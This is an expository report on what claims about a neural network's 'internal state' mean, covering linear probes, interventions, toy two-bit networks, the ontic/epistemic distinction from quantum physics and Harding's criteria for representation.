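# What "internal state" means in claims about neural network representations and probing

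## What "internal state" can refer to in a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps, and researchers can inspect the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, describe these numbers as states and representations. They write that a language model represents a word's part of speech, or knows that a sentence is false. Their evidence is usually a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict the property from the numbers inside the network, without changing the network. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about what such claims mean.

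*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a small language model on 1,200 logic problems. Each problem had premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model had to answer in one word, YES or NO, whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others had been made invalid by a single edit. The model answered YES every time. Yet a linear classifier reading the model's activations at layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even on logical structures absent from the classifier's training data. (AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Results like this are usually taken to mean that the model knows more than its answers show.

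Of that gloss's three readings, the internal one is that the network computes whether the conclusion follows and some of its activations encode the verdict. This would be true even if nobody had ever trained a probe. The probe reading is only that a classifier of a stated kind can predict validity from the activations on stated data. Villuri and colleagues define their terms in this second way. The model "knows" the verdict at a layer to the degree that a linear observer can predict it from that layer, and "expresses" the verdict to the degree that one can predict it from the answer.

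On the behavioural reading, the gloss is about what the model does, or would do in other conditions. Someone who looks only at the 1,200 answers will conclude that the model does not know the verdict at all. But the same model got 81.9% right when the experimenters put four worked examples before each problem, and anyone who also considers that result may disagree.

### Activations, layers and weights

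A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds something to the vector at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step like this, leaving out some rescaling:

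h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the intermediate sum after the attention term is added. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

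An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position for one input, so it belongs to a single run. The small model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 29 such vectors at the last position of a prompt, one before the first layer and one after each of the 28 layers, and each vector contains 2,048 numbers. The weights are the numbers in the matrices that transform these vectors. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input and exist even when the network isn't running.

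### Probes and interventions

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure formally. A researcher runs a model f, already trained on its own task, on inputs x and records the activation f_l(x) at layer l. The researcher labels each input with the property of interest, z, trains a second function g to predict z from f_l(x), and then scores g. The score depends on g and the labelled examples as well as on f and f's own training data, so it never measures the network alone.

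For a yes-or-no property the commonest probe is linear. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the standard form, here with c for the constant:

p = sigmoid(w·h + c)

The activation is h, and w·h is a weighted sum of its entries. The sigmoid function maps the result to a value p between 0 and 1, which serves as a probability. Training adjusts w and c to make p high on examples that have the property and low on the rest. The points where p equals one half form a flat boundary in the space of activations, and a linear probe succeeds to the extent that such a boundary can separate the two classes. The vector w gives a direction in that space, perpendicular to the boundary.

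A non-linear probe has one or more hidden layers and can draw curved boundaries. A probe family is the set of functions a probe can be chosen from. Researchers usually keep the family small because, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains, claims based on probes risk becoming trivial without a restriction to simple functions, since a powerful enough probe could compute the property itself. A property is decodable, relative to a given kind of probe and a given dataset, when a probe of that kind can predict it from activations on that data.

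Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from decodability. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) identify a strong assumption behind much of this work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it from the activations. Belinkov found that researchers took a good score as a sign of the quality, readability or extractability of information, often without defining those terms precisely, and took a poor score as a sign that the information was missing or unusable. He also pointed out that early work largely assumed that the model uses the information the probe finds. Here, "use" means that the network's later computation depends on the information.

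To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers intervene by changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One is to erase a probe's direction by replacing h with h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w, which makes w·h zero for every input, so that probe can no longer distinguish inputs. Another is activation patching, which copies part of an activation from a run on an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it. A third is steering, which adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activation. If the output changes as expected, that is evidence that the network used what was changed. A null result is weaker evidence that the network did not use it, because a redundant copy of the information elsewhere in the network may have preserved the behaviour.

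### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as the ink and paper of a map, from its content, such as the place the map shows. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a LessWrong essay by a philosopher, applies this distinction to neural networks, where the vehicle might be a single unit or a direction in activation space, and the content might be a dog's head or the property of having fur. The essay observes that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. One well-known paper on image models uses it for parts of the network that weights connect and also for things in the picture that the network detects, such as a cat's whiskers.

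A probing experiment uses labels to fix a candidate content in advance and proposes a vehicle for it, such as the direction w. It can be right about one and wrong about the other. A direction that predicts the label "dog" in a set of photographs may carry the content "fluffy-looking thing", and the probe's score will not distinguish the two contents unless the photographs include fluffy things that are not dogs. Contents also differ in kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, distinguishes concepts, such as those of an object or a property, from propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France. This distinction matters for claims about belief, because one can believe a proposition about Paris but cannot believe the city itself.

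### What people call a "state"

The word "state" is even looser. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, uses "internal state" as a neutral term for anything measured inside a system, such as the activity of hidden units, whether or not it represents anything. Machine-learning papers mostly use it to mean activations. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), for example, describes a language model's internal state as layers of activations that encode information about tokens. Nobody disputes that a network has internal states in this sense, and claiming only this would be of little interest.

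Engineers also use "state" to mean the key-value cache, which a model keeps while it generates text. For each token so far, at each layer, the model multiplies the activation by two learned matrices to get a key vector and a value vector, which later tokens use through attention. Storing these vectors saves the model from recomputing them for each new token. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) puts the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens, on a model with 70 billion weights, at about 80 gigabytes. But Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, point out that the keys and values follow deterministically from the residual stream. They generated 30 tokens with and without the cache on six models of up to 4 billion weights, each time choosing the highest-scoring token, and got identical text. (In layers where attention covers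 only a sliding window of recent tokens, rebuilding the keys also takes some position information.) The residual stream in turn follows from the tokens and the weights, so the cache can't hold any information that the text and the weights don't already determine.

The network has internal states even though every activation follows from the tokens and the weights. A quantity that can be recomputed from them can still play a part in producing the output.

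"Internal state" sometimes refers to a condition of the world. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) speaks of internal states that track entities, relations and even truth values. In the best-known case, Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, tracks the position on the board. Researchers decode this position, which is a state of the game, from an activation, which is a state of the network. The game is also distinct from the lists of moves, which are all the network receives. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* criticizes the probing literature for not always distinguishing the world from the data about it.

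"Internal state" can also refer to a psychological state, such as believing a sentence or intending to deceive. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes a 2023 experiment in which a classifier on the hidden layers of two language models told true sentences from false ones 71% of the time, compared with 53% for prompting the models with a few examples. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models' internal states contain latent information about falsity. Saying that a model believes a sentence is false is a much stronger claim. Baker and colleagues treat a belief as a representation of how the world is, which can be true or false, and they note that most philosophical accounts of knowledge require something more, such as justification.

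Finally, a state can be a lasting disposition. People say that a model knows the capital of France even when it isn't running, and at those times it has weights but no activations. Barez and colleagues review evidence that language models store factual associations largely in the weights of their MLPs. Researchers still tend to measure the disposition by running the model. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to outputs, pairs each question with a correct and an incorrect answer and trains a linear probe to tell them apart from the activation at the last token. It uses the probe's average score on correct answers as its measure of retained knowledge, so the measurement comes from activations even if the knowledge is stored in the weights.

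### Two networks with the same answers

Two very small, fully specified networks make the three readings easier to compare. Each takes two bits, a and b, and has a hidden layer of two units. Network 1 copies the bits into its hidden units and outputs b. Network 2 puts a in its first hidden unit and a XOR b in its second, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1. It outputs the XOR of its hidden units, which is also b because a XOR (a XOR b) = b.

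| a | b | Hidden units, network 1 | Hidden units, network 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

A linear probe can recover a perfectly from the first hidden unit of either network. In network 1, another linear probe can recover b from the second unit. In network 2, no linear probe gets b right on all four inputs. For a probe on hidden units h₁ and h₂ to do so, its score, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + c, would have to be positive at (h₁, h₂) = (0, 1) and (1, 0), and adding those two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. The score would also have to be zero or less at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and adding those conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, which contradicts the first inequality.

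A linear probe can classify at most three of the four inputs correctly. For instance, the score h₁ + h₂ − ½ gives the wrong answer only where a is 1 and b is 0. Ordinary logistic regression on the four inputs does worse, because its best fit sets every weight to zero and returns a probability of one half for every input. A non-linear probe can recover b exactly, since h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂ equals b in every row.

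On the probe reading, then, network 1 represents both bits. Network 2 represents both if the probe family includes products of units, but only a if the family is linear. The linear result is odd, because a makes no difference to network 2's answers and b is the bit it always returns. A defender of the reading will reply that there is no contradiction, because "decodable" was always short for "decodable by this family". Formal measures of decodable information explicitly depend on the probe family.

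Under the behavioural reading, the two networks have the same states because they give the same answer to all four possible inputs. Both respond to b, but neither has any state concerning a, because changing a never changes an answer.

On the internal reading, one has to look at how each network produces its output. In network 1, the second hidden unit carries b, and the output depends on it. The first unit carries a, but nothing downstream uses it, so flipping that unit leaves the output unchanged. Whether network 1 represents a therefore depends on whether representation requires use. Baker and colleagues sort existing concepts of representation into levels. Network 1 represents a at the least demanding level, where carrying information is enough, but not at the level that requires use.

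Network 2 is harder to describe because neither hidden unit holds b by itself. The two units together determine b, and the output step extracts it. One can say that the hidden layer represents b across both units, or that the network computes b only at the end; the wiring is the same either way. The first unit carries a, and flipping that unit alone flips the output, so the network seems to use a even though its answers never depend on a. However, flipping only the first unit produces the activation that the network would have computed if a and b had both been different. To change a and keep b, one must flip both units, and then the output does not change. Whether the network uses a therefore depends on which of these edits counts as changing a.

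The unused bit in network 1 has a counterpart in a full-size model. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes on a language model distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% balanced accuracy at layer 32. However, the model's reasoning behaviour did not vary with the mode, and interventions found no functional link between the separation and the reasoning. The probe's label also misdescribed what the probe had detected. The first unit of network 1 did contain bit a, even though the network didn't use it, whereas the separation between modes in the language model came entirely from differences in task format.

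## Ontic and epistemic states in physics, and what carries over to networks

Physicists have long argued about whether the states in quantum theory describe a system or what somebody knows about it. In the 1920s and 1930s, Albert Einstein held that physics tries to grasp a reality independent of observation, while Niels Bohr held that it concerns what we can say about nature. The philosopher Erhard Scheibe later introduced the terms "ontic state" and "epistemic state" for the two perspectives, and the chemist Hans Primas built the distinction into the mathematics of quantum theory. Atmanspacher and Primas (2002), in *Epistemic and Ontic Quantum Realities*, argue that Bohr's and Einstein's positions can be combined, because the two men meant different things by "reality".

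An ontic state is the exact condition of a system, including all its properties. It doesn't depend on whether anyone can find it out, and usually nobody can. An epistemic state describes what an observer can learn about the system by measuring it, so it depends partly on which measurements the observer makes.

### Points and probabilities

Atmanspacher's *Determinism Is Ontic, Determinability Is Epistemic* illustrates the distinction with classical mechanics, where it is easiest to see. A particle moving along a line has a position and a momentum, and these two numbers are the coordinates of a point in a plane. For N particles in three-dimensional space, the point has 6N coordinates. The set of all such points is the phase space, and the ontic state is a single point x in it. The epistemic state is a probability measure μ, where μ(A) is the probability that x lies in region A of the phase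 space. Because instruments have limited precision, an observer in practice divides the space into a finite number of cells. If x moves within one cell, the ontic state changes but the observer can't detect the change.

A simple system shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose the ontic state is a number between 0 and 1, and at each step the system doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this shifts every digit one place to the left and deletes the first. The rule leaves nothing to chance. But an observer who starts out knowing ten binary digits knows only nine digits of the next state, and after ten steps has no idea where the state is. Atmanspacher gives an approximate general formula for this loss of information:

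I(t) = I(0) − ht

Here h measures how fast the dynamics pulls neighbouring points apart. In the doubling example it is one bit per step.

Inferring from the failed predictions that the system is indeterministic treats a fact about the observer as a fact about the system. Atmanspacher and Primas quote a warning from the philosophers Fetzer and Almeder that giving an ontic answer to an epistemic question, or the reverse, "normally commits a category mistake". In the classical case, the measure μ belongs to a different mathematical space from the phase-space point x, so it is not a blurry version of x and can't specify where x is. Nor does x alone determine what an observer can predict, because that also depends on the cells. Atmanspacher and Primas add that one ontic description can give rise to many epistemic descriptions that aren't equivalent. To derive one of them, a physicist has to specify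 a context, which determines what counts as relevant.

### Relative to a level

Atmanspacher and Kronz (1999), in *Relative Onticity*, hold that a state is ontic or epistemic only relative to a level of description. A physicist who starts from nuclei and electrons arrives at the water molecule by ignoring details such as the forces inside the nuclei, and at that level the molecule is an epistemic description. A molecular biologist takes molecules as given and treats their states as ontic. Similarly, one can describe a forest epistemically as many trees or ontically as a single ecosystem. Calling something epistemic at one level doesn't make it unreal. Temperature appears only in a statistical description of many molecules, but Atmanspacher and Kronz remark that anyone who has burned their fingers will doubt that it is merely a descriptive tool.

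They still hold that some descriptions are better than others. They think chemists should treat molecules as made of nuclei and electrons rather than atoms, because nobody knows how atoms would interact as entities in themselves. They also want an explanation of why a forest divides more naturally into trees than into odd mixtures of parts of trees. They suggest that good decompositions are stable, so that a slight change of context does not usually produce a different one, but say that formalizing this remains an open problem.

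### The overlap test

Harrigan and Spekkens (2007), in *Einstein, incompleteness, and the epistemic view of quantum states*, turned the question about quantum states into a mathematical test. A quantum state, written ψ, is what physicists use to calculate the probabilities of measurement results once they have prepared a system in a certain way. Harrigan and Spekkens suppose that the system also has an ontic state λ, which is a complete specification of its properties. A preparation P need not fix λ exactly, so it comes with a probability distribution over ontic states, p(λ|P), which they call the epistemic state. A measurement M need not reveal λ either. It has a response function, p(k|λ,M), which gives the probability of outcome k when the system is in λ. Averaging the response function over the distribution must give the probabilities that quantum theory predicts:

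p(k|M,P) = ∫ p(k|λ,M) p(λ|P) dλ

The test asks whether two different quantum states, ψ and φ, can ever go with the same ontic state. If

p(λ|P_ψ) p(λ|P_φ) = 0 for all λ

holds for every such pair, then λ determines ψ, and Harrigan and Spekkens call the model ψ-ontic. If the distributions overlap for some pair, they call it ψ-epistemic, because two systems could then be in exactly the same condition and still have different quantum states. As a toy case, take four ontic states numbered 1 to 4. A preparation that yields 1 or 2 doesn't overlap with one that yields 3 or 4, but it does overlap with one that yields 2 or 3, since a system in state 2 could have come from either.

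Models that make the same predictions can give different results on the test. Harrigan and Spekkens show this with two models of the simplest quantum system, whose quantum states correspond to arrows ψ of length one in three dimensions. In both models, a measurement along φ gives a positive result with probability ½(1 + ψ·φ), as quantum theory requires. In the Bell–Mermin model, the ontic state is a pair of arrows, ψ itself and a second that points in a random direction. The result is positive when the sum of the two arrows points into the hemisphere around φ. Different quantum states never overlap in this model, because their first arrows differ. In the Kochen–Specker model, the ontic state is a single arrow λ, and the result is positive when λ lies in the hemisphere around φ. Preparing ψ spreads λ over the hemisphere around ψ, with a density proportional to the cosine of the angle between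 λ and ψ. Any two of these hemispheres overlap unless they are exact opposites, so different quantum states can share the same λ.

The two models are also closely related. Measurement results in the Bell–Mermin model depend only on the sum of the two arrows. If we discard their difference, which never affects a result, and rescale the sum to length one, we get the Kochen–Specker model, and ψ changes from ontic to epistemic.

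*On the Classification between ψ-Ontic and ψ-Epistemic Ontological Models*, a 2020 paper on Harrigan and Spekkens's scheme, describes how they also use the test to interpret a 1935 letter from Einstein to Schrödinger. On their reading, Einstein argues that an experimenter can assign different quantum states to a distant system B by choosing between measurements on a system A. If nothing done to A can affect B, the same real state of B goes with several quantum states, which is an overlap. Harrigan and Spekkens conclude that Einstein wanted a theory in which quantum states represent only our knowledge.

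### Luc's objection

Luc (2022) argues in *States vs. Changes of States* that the test does not separate reality from knowledge. Knowledge is factive, so nobody can know something false. If an observer knows that λ lies in a certain region, then λ does lie there, so a state that represents the observer's knowledge also represents something about the system and is never "mere knowledge". Talking about beliefs instead, which may be false, would remove the reason for treating overlap as the sign of an epistemic state, because two people could hold beliefs with disjoint distributions about a system in a single ontic state.

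Luc's main example is about mass. Suppose we describe objects with the intervals 0–4 kg, 4–8 kg, 8–12 kg and so on. These don't overlap, so they are ontic by the test. Adding the intervals 1–5 kg, 2–6 kg and so on creates overlaps, which makes the interval 0–4 kg epistemic. But a 3.5 kg object lies between 0 and 4 kg regardless of which other intervals are listed. Disjoint intervals may also just reflect the equipment, since a balance with only 4 kg weights would produce them.

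Luc argues that if states fix the exact value of some property, the distributions for different values are disjoint, but disjoint distributions don't imply that any such property is fixed. This is a reply to a defender who might say that an ontic state must give the exact value of some property, and that disjoint distributions are a sign of this. Suppose the ontic state consists of two properties, f and g, each with two possible values. One set contains the states (f₁, g₁) and (f₂, g₂), and the other contains (f₁, g₂) and (f₂, g₁). The sets are disjoint, but knowing which set a system is in does not tell you the value of either property. The second network in the previous section has this structure, since the sets of hidden-unit patterns for b = 0 and b = 1 are disjoint but neither unit has a fixed value within a set.

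This seems right as a criticism of the names, but it doesn't affect the mathematics, and the test still shows whether one variable determines another. Luc mentions that Schlosshauer and Fine call the two kinds of model "segregated" and "mixed". Those less loaded names would have avoided much of the problem.

Luc proposes replacing the original question with whether a change of state is ontic or epistemic. Suppose you have lost your keys somewhere in the house. As you search room by room, the region where they might be shrinks, but the keys stay where they are. The same set of regions can describe where the keys are and where you think they are, so you can't tell from the regions alone whether a state is ontic or epistemic. But the change during the search is epistemic, because only your beliefs about the keys' location changed.

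Luc applies this to the sudden change in a quantum state after a measurement. If an electron's spin is measured vertically, then horizontally, then vertically again, its state can go from "up" to "right" and back to "up". If both changes were only changes of belief, and each one an improvement, then "right" would be better than "up" and "up" better than "right", which is impossible. Luc concludes that these changes cannot always be successful updates of belief about an unchanged system, but cautions that there is no general formal criterion for telling the two kinds of change apart.

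### Activations as ontic states

These definitions were made for physics, and applying them to probes is this report's own extension. Physicists usually can't observe the ontic state, whereas anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation exactly without disturbing anything. The uncertainty is about the higher-level description, such as whether a certain pattern of activations amounts to a verdict that a conclusion is valid. The activations are ontic only relative to this inquiry, since a chip engineer could treat the same numbers as a summary of voltages.

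To run the overlap test, let λ be the activation h, and let a preparation consist of giving the network a prompt drawn at random from those with a certain label z. The response function is then the probability that the rest of the network, continuing from h, gives a particular answer. (For this, h has to include the activations at every position in the layer, since later layers can read all of them through attention.) The candidate property passes the test if

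p(h|z = 1) p(h|z = 0) = 0 for all h

In other words, no activation ever comes both from a prompt with the property and from a prompt without it.

In the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the property is whether the conclusion follows. The model answered YES to every problem, so running the test on its one-word answers gives complete overlap. Running it on activations could give no overlap. The linear classifier's AUC of 0.96 implies that its scores overlapped slightly, but two different activations can have the same score because a score reduces a whole vector to one number.

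Passing the test on activations proves very little, however. If different prompts always produce different activations, each activation comes from only one prompt, so no activation can come from both a prompt with the property and a prompt without it. Every property that the prompt fixes therefore passes, including whether the prompt contains an even number of letters. A network with random weights would also pass if it kept all the prompts distinct. A later section discusses a theorem that gives conditions under which transformers keep prompts distinct.

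Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If two prompts with different labels produce identical activations throughout a layer, nothing computed from that layer alone can distinguish them. A property that the prompt doesn't determine can fail the test in any network. For example, if an honest user and a liar type the same words, the activations are identical, and no probe can be used to determine which of them is typing.

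Probing experiments avoid triviality by requiring more than the absence of overlap. A linear probe divides activation space into two cells with a flat boundary, much as Atmanspacher's observer divides phase space, and the experimenter tests whether these cells separate the labels, ideally on prompts not used to train the probe. Few arbitrary properties of prompts would pass this test. But the result now depends heavily on the choice of cells, which the researcher made. Atmanspacher and Kronz's stability requirement suggests checking whether the boundary moves far when the prompts are slightly reworded. If it does, it is a poor candidate for a real division in the network.

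The overlap test also doesn't show whether a network uses a bit to produce its output. In both of the two-bit networks from the previous section, all four inputs produce different hidden patterns, so both bits pass the test. But in network 1, the output never depends on the first hidden unit. If we drop that unit from the description, as Harrigan and Spekkens drop the idle variable from the Bell–Mermin model, bit a fails the test, because the remaining unit has the same value for a = 0 and a = 1. Whether a counts as ontic therefore depends on whether the description includes parts of the network that don't affect its output. Zhang and colleagues, whose proposal has its own section below, go further and define an "ontic state" relative to a set of queries.

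Luc's mass example also applies to networks. Suppose a researcher labels prompts by length, as 1–4 tokens, 5–8 tokens and so on. The corresponding sets of activations are disjoint if different prompts produce different activations. If the labels are instead 1–5 tokens and 2–6 tokens, the sets overlap, because a four-token prompt has both labels. The network is the same in both cases. Similarly, a real dataset may have categories such as "deceptive" and "evasive" that can easily both apply to one prompt. An overlap between their sets of activations may result only from how the researcher defined the categories.

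Her point about factivity counts against the common objection to probing results that a property is only decodable and not really in the network. If a linear probe puts the activation h on the positive side of its boundary, then w·h + c > 0, and this would be true of h even if nobody had trained the probe. Such facts are extremely easy to find, because every direction in activation space supplies some. The dispute is about whether this one should be called "the model's verdict on validity", and we can't settle that from the inequality.

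### Changing the probe and changing the network

Luc's question about changes is much easier to answer for activations than for quantum systems. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for validity, then retrains it on better data, and the new version classifies a conclusion as invalid that the old version classified as valid. The prompt, the weights and the activation are the same as before. Only the researcher's description has changed, as in the search for the keys. If the researcher instead adds a steering vector to the activation, or erases a direction from it, the network's state changes, regardless of any probe's output.

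Researchers can confuse the two kinds of change when they follow a model through further training. Suppose they train a new probe at each checkpoint and report that the model's representation of some property became clearer. Both the activations and the probe have changed, so a higher score could come from either, for example because the later probe had more training examples. Applying the old probe to the new activations holds the description fixed, but training may have moved the information to a different direction and adjusted the later layers to match. The old probe would then fail even though the network still had the information and used it.

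An activation can change ontically without changing the state that a researcher has named. In network 2, flipping both hidden units changes the activation but not the answer, because bit b stays the same. Comparing two vectors shows that the network changed, but whether its verdict changed is a question at the higher level of description. Experiments that intervene on activations try to answer that question by observing the output.

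### Other meanings of "epistemic state"

In the physicists' sense, an epistemic state belongs to an observer of the network, but machine-learning researchers may also use the phrase for the network's own uncertainty about the world. Suppose a probe estimates a probability of 0.7 that a model "represents" tomorrow as rainy. This is the probe's uncertainty about the model, and more training data for the probe might move the estimate to 0.95 with the model unchanged. The model could itself give rain a 70% chance, but the vector encoding that probability would be part of the network's ontic state. A probability distribution can be either kind of state. Atmanspacher notes that physicists can read a distribution over phase space as a statement about an ensemble of possible states, or treat the whole distribution as the ontic state, as in continuum mechanics.

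Some recent work uses "epistemic state" for a mode of reasoning. In *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask whether a language model produces a given word by recall, inference, speculation or guesswork, and whether its reasoning is becoming unstable. They cite work that finds correlations between hallucination and signals such as disagreement among repeated answers or changes in hidden states. But they say these signals vary by model and task, and that readers should treat references to a model's epistemic state as hypotheses, not validated diagnostics. If a model does switch from recall to guesswork, the switch is an ontic change in the physicists' sense, because the model's computation changes whether or not anyone has a probe that can detect it.

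## The view that state claims report internal facts

Realists about internal states take a claim such as "the network represents that the conclusion follows" to describe the network itself. They hold that the claim is true when some vehicle in the network carries that content and affects later computation because it carries it. An effect on computation isn't enough by itself, since adding a large random vector to an activation will usually change a model's output, and that change isn't evidence about content.

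A realist treats a probe as a measuring instrument, like a thermometer. In the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, a realist takes the classifier's high score as evidence that the model had worked out which conclusions were valid, not as the meaning of that claim. The model could have been in the same state even if the classifier had failed, because the information might have been in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The main argument for realism is that internal states help explain what a network does. When a network gives correct answers on inputs unlike any in its training data, a list of those answers doesn't explain how it does so, but a description of its intermediate computations might.

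### Representation and explanation

The philosopher Nicholas Shea develops this idea in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Roughly, he counts an outcome as one of a system's tasks if the system produces it in varied circumstances and a process such as natural selection or learning has favoured it. An internal state can then represent a condition in the world if its correlation with that condition helps explain how the system achieves the outcome. Suppose some cells in a rat's brain are active whenever the rat is in the north corner of a maze, which is also the coldest corner. If the rat relies on these cells to find food, their correlation with location, rather than with temperature, explains its success, so they represent location.

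Every direction in a network's activation space correlates with many properties of the input. On Shea's account, most of these correlations aren't representations, because they don't help explain how the network does what training has shaped it to do. The account also allows representations to be wrong. If the rat's cells become active in the south corner, the mistake explains why the rat goes the wrong way.

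Realism about states fits well with the ontic conception of explanation, which the philosophers Wesley Salmon and Carl Craver have defended. On this conception, an explanation of an event consists of the real things and processes that produced it. On the rival epistemic conception, an explanation makes the event understandable or predictable to someone, and may use convenient fictions to do so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are ontic and falsifiable, trace causes step by step, and concern the network rather than the software around it. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), gives the example of a pen that falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation traces causes step by step, but it isn't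 ontic, because there is no aether. An explanation that cites a representation the network doesn't have would fail for the same reason.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate steps it predicts match the network's activations. The explanation "it copies both bits and outputs the second" is behaviourally faithful to both of the two-bit networks in the first section, but explanatorily faithful only to network 1.

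They concede that the best explanation depends partly on who wants it. Steering a model may require only a rough account, while guaranteeing its safety requires a precise one, and in both cases researchers start from the concepts they already have. The choice of explanation is therefore relative to the researcher, but its truth need not be. Once the researcher has chosen a level of precision and a way to measure it, the activations determine whether the explanation matches them.

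### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns ideas like these into tests that use probes. Her criteria for saying that a network represents a property are information, use and misrepresentation. She doesn't offer them as a complete theory, since they leave largely open what fixes a representation's exact content. In her notation, h(s) is the activation for an input s, and h(D) is the pattern of activations over the inputs of a task D. A probe g takes an activation and returns a probability for each possible label of a property Z.

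The information criterion requires that h(D) carry information about Z, and she counts it as met if somebody can find a successful probe. A probe is successful if its average loss on inputs held back from training is below some threshold. The loss is cross-entropy, which is high when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. This is linked to the standard measure of shared information:

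I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label Z before seeing the activation h, and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z|h). If yes and no labels are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, so an expected loss of 0.3 bits means the activation carries at least 0.7 bits of information about the label. A high loss doesn't show that the information is absent, because a bad probe may have missed it.

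The use criterion requires that the network rely on this information in its task. To test this, a researcher applies an edit a to the activation that reduces the information about Z and leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the output gets worse. The edit meets the ablate condition if

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers. H here measures how uncertain the probe's prediction is. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.9 and "verb" 0.1, the uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, and an edit that moves these to 0.6 and 0.4 raises it to about 0.97 bits.

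The control condition covers "leaves everything else alone". For every other property Y, and every successful stand-in probe g_Y for it, the edit should satisfy

D_KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are the same. Harding's example is a language model, BERT, that has to fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose an edit removes the information that "man" is singular, and the preference disappears. If the edit also scrambled the model's parse of the sentence, the result doesn't show that the model was using grammatical number.

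The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong. This is different from carrying no information about it. The modify condition describes an edit that moves the stand-in probes towards some chosen distribution q over the labels:

D_KL(q ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D_KL(q ‖ g(h(s)))

Harding calls the edit a correct intervention if q is the true label and the control condition also holds. The activation misrepresents Z if this edit improves the output. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. We can edit the activation until the probes predict "noun". If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the result supports our suspicion.

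Under these criteria, network 1 doesn't represent a, because it carries that bit without using it. In network 2, flipping only the first hidden unit violates the control condition, because it also changes what a probe would read for b. Flipping both units meets the condition and leaves the answer unchanged, so network 2 doesn't use a either.

### Decoding by the later layers

Ideally, a researcher would check these conditions against how the later layers decode the activation, but those layers never compute an explicit label such as "noun". They also handle many properties at once, and we can infer little about how they handle grammatical categories from the exact arithmetic they perform. Harding therefore treats probes as proxies for the ways the later layers could decode an activation. If an edit makes Z harder to decode for every plausible proxy, it should make Z harder to decode for the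 later layers too.

The network limits which probes are plausible. If the later layers are linear, the probes should be linear. Probes should also be as simple as they can be while still succeeding, and they shouldn't succeed by memorizing examples, since the later layers presumably don't. Harding leaves the full list of constraints open and suggests training several successful probes and checking the conditions on all of them. Researchers also use probes just to find a promising layer, and a linear probe may be fine for that even if the later layers decode non-linearly.

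This removes an oddity in the probe reading. Under that reading, whether network 2 represented b depended on the probe family. Network 2's output step computes an XOR, so the researcher is not free to choose the family. A plausible proxy for that step must also be able to compute an XOR, and a probe that can do so recovers b perfectly.

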